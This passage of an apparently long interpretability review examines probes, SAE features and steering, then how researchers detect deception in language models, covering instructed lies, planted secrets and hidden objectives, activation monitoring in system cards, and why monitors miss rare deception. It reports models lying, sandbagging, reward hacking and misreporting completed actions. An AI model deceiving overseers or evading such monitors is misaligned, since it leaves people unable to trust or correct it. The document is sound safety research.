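where α_j is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 succeeded for none and changed only 1% of predictions.

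The table shows success rates for the last layer, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much. The number of neurons is in parentheses:

| Property | Linear probe weights | Gaussian search | Difference in class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
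| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The ranking by class means had usually come last in the probing tests, but here it had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 settings. The Gaussian search, which had found the best small sets for probing, was usually the worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

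That conclusion is sound, but the test may favor the ranking by class means. Each neuron's shift depends on its difference in means, so this ranking picks the neurons that shift the most, and some of its advantage may come from those larger shifts. With α up to 8, the shifts also go well past the other class's average, so the test shows more about what the neurons can do than about what they normally do. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, ranking by the linear probe's weights did about as well as ranking by class means.

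### Features that detect and features that act

SAE features show a similar split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. For each feature, they multiply its direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then calculate two numbers:

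- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also in this list.
- The output score measures how likely a token from the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both measures. Early layers contained mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, while features in the middle layers scored low on both.

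A probe for text about primary schools might well choose the first feature, but steering with that feature would do little to make the model write about schools. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several tasks and methods, picking the features most strongly associated with a behavior isn't the best way to steer it.

Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, while discarding features at random didn't help. Part of this gain is expected, because the output score and their main measure of success both count tokens from the same list. The gains were smaller on a separate benchmark, AxBench, where filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt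 scored about 1.07.

A model may still use a feature that has a low output score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that such a feature can affect attention instead, by changing which positions a token position attends to or how much later positions attend to it. The feature may not match a recognizable word on either side.

The effect of removing a feature can also depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature from Gemma-2-2B on many inputs and found that few features changed the word scores consistently. Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, had somewhat more consistent effects than those linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

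This makes sense because the output of a copying operation depends on what there is to copy. Suppose removing a feature lowers the score of the correct word by 3 in each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt has a different correct word. Averaged over all the prompts, each word's score falls by only 0.003. A researcher who looked only at these averages would miss the effect.

### When an intervention changes nothing

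If removing a unit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because other units may back it up. Suppose three neurons each output 1 on French text, and the next layer responds fully as long as their sum is at least 1. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, even though the layer needs at least one. This could be why removing the French neuron barely affected the largest Pythia model.

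Later layers can also restore information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The method had removed only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers may have rebuilt the part-of-speech information from what remained.

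Removing the whole group at once may solve this problem, but it can cause damage far beyond any one behavior. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features that the model could do without individually but that were clearly important together. When they suppressed all three, the model produced placeholder text even on unrelated tasks.

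Some null results come from how the experiment was set up. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested Gemma-2-2B on a task that asks for one of two names in a sentence. Accuracy stayed at 100% after the removal of 256 SAE features that had ranked as important in at least half of the examples. But removing each example's own most important features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. The paper concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. On another task, evaluating logical expressions, the model was right only 51% of the time before any features were removed, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

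A null result can come from a bug. In a small artificial network, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) first measured a steering effect of exactly zero. The feature pointed in the opposite direction from what the code assumed, so steering moved the output into a range that the network sets to zero. Steering in both directions would catch this mistake.

Whether steering a feature changes the output can also depend on the steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features with almost no effect on the output. Of those left at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% still didn't respond within the range of strengths tested, compared with 2.7% at layer 20.

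### When an intervention does damage

A positive result needs controls, because removing almost any large set of units harms a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses two of them, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers removed a circuit consisting of the units that mattered in at least half of the examples. They compared this with removing a random set of the same size and calculated

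necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

They also removed the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit. The table gives averages for two ways of estimating which units matter:

| Units in the circuit | Estimation method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
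|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row shows why a random control isn't enough. Removing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing random parts did, but removing another task's circuit hurt it about as much. The circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that the model seems to need for everything. The neuron circuits were much more specific, even though few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

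In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons, with roughly a tenth as many units. On the four tasks where the feature circuits had a clear effect, the model lost 55 to 100% of its accuracy when a task's own circuit was removed. It still lost 26 to 31% when another task's circuit was removed, so a good part of the loss was not specific to the task.

The random features must be comparable to the selected ones. Most SAE features are zero on any given input, so removing random ones from the whole dictionary may have no effect, which would make it too easy for the selected features to look important. The researchers therefore drew their random features only from those that could have affected at least one training example. For steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use a random direction with matched geometry as a control. The difference between selected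 and random features can be small. For Gemma's hallucination neurons, random neurons from the same layers produced more than half of the drop in accuracy.

SAEs with nearly random directions edited facts about as well as trained SAEs did, so even a precise edit doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own units.

### Editing neurons for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce it in Gemma 2 by changing only the parts of the model that best predict it. They separate detecting sycophancy from intervening on it, because a better detector doesn't guarantee a better remedy. Their procedure was:

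1. Collect sycophantic and neutral answers, and record how strongly each SAE feature responds to them in several layers.
2. Train a linear probe on the features to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
3. Use the SAE's decoder to convert the probe's weights on features into weights on what they call neurons.
4. Keep the neurons with the largest weights, about 3% of the total.
5. Train the model to give neutral answers to leading questions, updating only the weights connected to those neurons.

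From the description, these "neurons" seem to be coordinates of an MLP layer's input and output vectors, not the units inside it. An extra term in the training objective penalized the model for departing from its original predictions.

The table shows how often the models preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one, in percent:

| Topic of the questions | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
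|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a reduction on all three topics, but their figures show a large increase for politics. The results near 50% for the smaller model are also ambiguous, because a model that chose between the two answers at random would also score about 50%. On other tests, both models copied the user's position less, but accepted delusional statements slightly more often.

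It isn't clear that the choice of neurons mattered. Selecting them with a probe on raw activations gave broadly similar results, better on some tests and worse on others. The researchers didn't compare the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones, so training on neutral answers might have had much the same effect whichever neurons they trained. They also didn't test general abilities such as answering factual questions, although they warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other things. The study shows that training the selected neurons changes behavior, but not that those neurons are the source of sycophancy or that the model's other abilities were unaffected.

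### When use matters

A claim that a model gave an answer *because of* certain features needs support from interventions. Anyone who wants to edit the model also needs interventions, because the selected feature may only be a near-copy of the one the model relies on. They also have to check what else the edit changes.

A monitor only has to predict, so if a few features reliably flag French texts or doubtful answers, it doesn't matter whether the model uses them. Similarly, an epigenetic clock can help predict deaths even if its sites play no part in aging. But the monitor needs new tests after any further training, because training could alter a feature that the model doesn't use without visibly changing what the model writes.

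## What if there are no reliable labels, as with deception?

Anyone who knows French can check whether a probe has correctly labeled a text as French, but there is no similar check for whether a model is trying to mislead its user, has a hidden objective or is aware of being tested. Researchers therefore train probes on a stand-in, such as answers a model gives when told to lie. The first epigenetic clocks similarly used chronological age in place of biological age. A probe can do very well on its stand-in, but results on other kinds of lies range from fairly good to worse than guessing.

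### Why a false answer isn't enough

A false answer may be an honest mistake rather than deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They compare it with deception in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A probe that detects its wrong answers might miss a deliberate plan to deceive, because the two may have little in common inside the network.

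Role-play also makes deception labels uncertain. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

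A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini claims to be Qwen after being told that it is, the claim is false but may not be a lie.

Even a deliberate wrong answer can be hard to label as deceptive or not. In an early version of a dataset from Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors, the user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation that this was meant to disrupt the user's plan. Since the explanation reveals that the answer is wrong on purpose, the answer was probably not meant to fool the user.

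Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include a plan to deceive. Such a plan gives a much clearer label. But if every positive example contains a written plan, a probe may learn to detect the writing and miss deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

### From instructed lies to unprompted ones

Suppose a probe separates honest answers from answers that a model gave when told to lie. The conclusion that it would also detect an unprompted attempt to mislead someone depends on four premises:

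1. The training examples contain deception. It would help to show that the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie, however the question is worded, and that it acts on that answer.
2. The probe responds to the deception and not to something that accompanies it, such as the instruction to lie. Tests for confounds can support this.
3. Unprompted deception produces a similar pattern of activations. The best evidence would be success on kinds of deception that were absent from the training data, including cases where a model's actions contradict its words.
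4. The pattern still holds where someone will use the probe. This requires new tests after any further training of the model, and a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

Even if a probe scores well on more instructed lies, all four remain open. Showing that unprompted deception looks similar is especially hard because it requires confirmed cases. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies may generalize to strategic ones, but they object that researchers currently have no good way to test this.

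### Probes trained on instructed lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained dense probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse the main idea on a smaller Llama model:

1. Take a true statement and present it as the model's answer to a request for a fact.
2. Make two copies, one with an instruction that describes the assistant as honest and one that describes it as deceptive.
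3. Cut off the last five words of the answer, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely.
4. Train a probe to tell the copies apart from the activations on the rest of the answer.

The probe can't succeed by recognizing false statements, because it is applied to the same words in both copies. But attention carries information from the instruction to those words, so the probe may detect only that the prompt mentioned deception.

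Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore tested their probes on different tasks. In one, a model acting as a trading assistant conceals insider trading. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression on the activations distinguished deceptive responses from unrelated conversations better than the alternatives, which included probes on SAE features.

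Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of the same datasets to study transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on lies told in role-play and tested them on the trading and sandbagging tasks. They also tried using only a few principal components of the training activations. A language model described the examples at both extremes of each component and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other settings, and the researchers kept the 19 components with the highest ratings. For comparison, they also searched for the best components using labels from the test task. The table gives AUC:

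| Test task | Full probe | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on an insider trade | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the activations contained the information, so the full probe failed because its weights didn't carry over. On a third task, the full probe already reached 0.87, which left little room for improvement.

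This is one of the few cases where a small subset beats a dense probe under distribution shift. However, finding the best subsets, which had 8 to 15 components, required labels from the test task, and those labels are missing for unprompted deception. Choosing components by description doesn't require those labels, but it helped much less with sandbagging. Like the epigenetic clocks built from principal components, these probes are not sparse in the usual sense.

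Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw activations with SAE features directly. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lies. These are the AUCs for logistic regression on Gemma-2-27B:

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
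| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These results show that SAE features didn't solve the problem of transfer, but they don't test small subsets, because the SAE probes used all 131,072 features. For the last kind of lie, a probe on a Mistral model had an AUC of only 0.13 to 0.14, depending on the layer. Reversing its scores would give about 0.87, but a researcher would need labeled examples to know to reverse them.

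It is also hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the probe. A model that denies having dangerous knowledge may just be repeating a response it learned in safety training. If so, the "deceptive" label is wrong, and a good deception probe should give those answers a low score.

Information about deception may also not be confined to a small set of features. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive arguments for plausible but wrong answers, and the best probes were more than 90% accurate. By repeatedly removing directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, they found 20 to nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A few of these might still be enough to detect deception, but suppressing those few would leave many others.

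### Features labeled "deception"

An SAE seems to help when labels are missing, because a researcher can search its dictionary for features described as deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a game in which the model secretly leads one faction. The other players ask which side it is on, and lying gives it the best chance of winning. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

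In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labeled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The researchers also raised and lowered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but none of these changes prevented lying. Applying the same method to banana features did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

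Misleading automatic labels may explain this result. A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" could respond to stories *about* betrayal, while a lie about which side a player is on reads just like an honest answer. Or the model may have treated the lie as a legitimate move in a game, in which case an inactive deception feature might be correct. The results are preliminary, with only 2 to 30 games per model.

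In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared features between responses in which the model made an illegal trade and those in which it refused. The two groups separated clearly in their plots. But the features that differed most included ones for quantities in structured data, securities regulation and financial transactions. These could separate trades from refusals without detecting deception. With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some would also differ by chance.

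### Models with planted secrets

Another stand-in is a model that researchers have trained to keep a secret. They know the secret, so they can check whether a readout reveals it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used the user's gender as one such secret. The training data never stated the gender, but it included 500 examples of answers that fit a user of one gender, as well as examples in which the model denied knowing it.

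The researchers then asked questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained model did far better than the original, and about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender. This is fairly strong evidence that the trained model had the knowledge it denied having.

They gave another language model, the auditor, a list of SAE features to help it guess the secret. To choose the features, they calculated

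score(f) = (average activation of f on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d_f)

where d_f measures how often the feature is active in general. The score is high for features that are strongly active here but rare elsewhere. SAE features consistently helped the auditor, but prompting tricks worked better. In the most effective one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

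A single feature can reveal a lot about a model's secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gave hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it. One of 16,000 SAE features corresponded to that word and was strongly active on several tokens. But a word is probably easier to detect than an intention. Smiles are common in ordinary text, so an SAE is likely to have a feature for them, and the model needs the word to give good hints.

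Hidden objectives are closer to what safety researchers worry about. For a 2025 audit at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams. Three teams discovered this objective. They could use several methods, including SAE features, so their success doesn't show how much the features contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool helped on its own. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. SAE features helped little overall, while the best tool, which tested many automatically written text openings, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

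The features did help a lot with one model, which was trained to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheats on coding tests. A feature for the format of programming contest problems was a clue to this, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behavior. A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

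Changing a model's activations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often falsely confessed to misbehavior, which misled the agent. Such confessions are therefore a poor source of labels.

Planted secrets remove much of the doubt about labels, but they may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model. An objective that developed gradually throughout training could be more diffuse.

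### Internal readouts in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It also covers experiments in which researchers suppress the model's internal representations of this awareness and look for changes in behavior, including in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. An Anthropic system card from early 2026 includes similar experiments.

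If a model behaves worse after such a suppression, its good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test. But the suppression may also have affected something else, so these experiments need the same controls as any other intervention.

By April 2026, Anthropic was monitoring activations on a large scale while training Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system used SAE features for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness to flag training transcripts, according to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

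Using such features to flag a transcript for closer reading is sensible, because a mistake wastes only some reading time. But the inactive deception features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game suggest that the labels still need checking.

### Comparing what a model says with what it did

Labels are more reliable when a model takes actions, because its account of those actions can be checked against a record. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps under various kinds of pressure. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A judge model compared each report with the record. It classified about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

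Zhang and colleagues define a report as deceptive if it is materially misleading, whatever the model intended. Their labels therefore can't show whether the model meant to deceive.

They also trained dense probes for misleading reports. For false claims in Gemini transcripts, the AUC was 0.979. But when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe detected only 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts. It detected 21 at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A high AUC is therefore little help when monitoring for rare events, where only the strictest cut-offs are usable.

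These probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. They can't detect what Gemini intended because they never read Gemini's activations. They may detect a conflict between the report and the record, which is useful, but that conflict is a property of the text.

### One deceptive answer in 10,000

Even a probe that works well on real deception would give mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a share π of answers is deceptive, and a probe flags a share r of the deceptive answers (its recall) and a share f of the honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

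precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a probe with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a million answers, the results are:

| Deceptive answers | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 237,500 | 7,500 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The same probe can look excellent on a test set where a quarter of the answers are deceptive, yet more than 99% of its alarms can be false in everyday use. For half the alarms in the last row to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would need about 32,000 honest answers with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' test of false claims had only 295 negative transcripts.

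Labels have the same problem, because a judge that wrongly classified 1% of honest answers as deceptive would produce about 10,000 false cases in a million answers, alongside at most 100 real ones. Researchers therefore can't get clean examples of rare deception just by running a judge on everyday conversations.

### Triage, leads and verdicts

The probe in the last row would still be useful for deciding which answers to examine first. Someone who read all 10,094 flagged answers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one. This only works if the reviewer has another way to recognize deception, such as a record of the model's actions.

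A readout can also provide a lead. In the AI regulation case, the investigator used the features to decide what to ask the model about, and the model's answers then provided the evidence. A wrong lead wastes time but does little other harm if the investigator tests it and keeps looking elsewhere.

One probe's alarm isn't enough to show that a particular answer was deceptive. If two probes made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would help, leaving about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. But two probes trained on the same instructed lies will probably make many of the same mistakes.

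Counting alarms over many answers is a little more promising. An honest model would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 answers, while one that deceived in 1% of them would set off about 194. But an honest model would also set off about 200 if the false-alarm rate doubled on an unfamiliar kind of text. And if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the expected count would rise by only about one.

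A lack of alarms doesn't prove that a model is honest either. A probe that catches 95% of instructed lies may catch a much smaller share of the lies that nobody asked for, and on some kinds of lies, Moustafa and colleagues' probes gave deceptive answers lower scores than honest ones.
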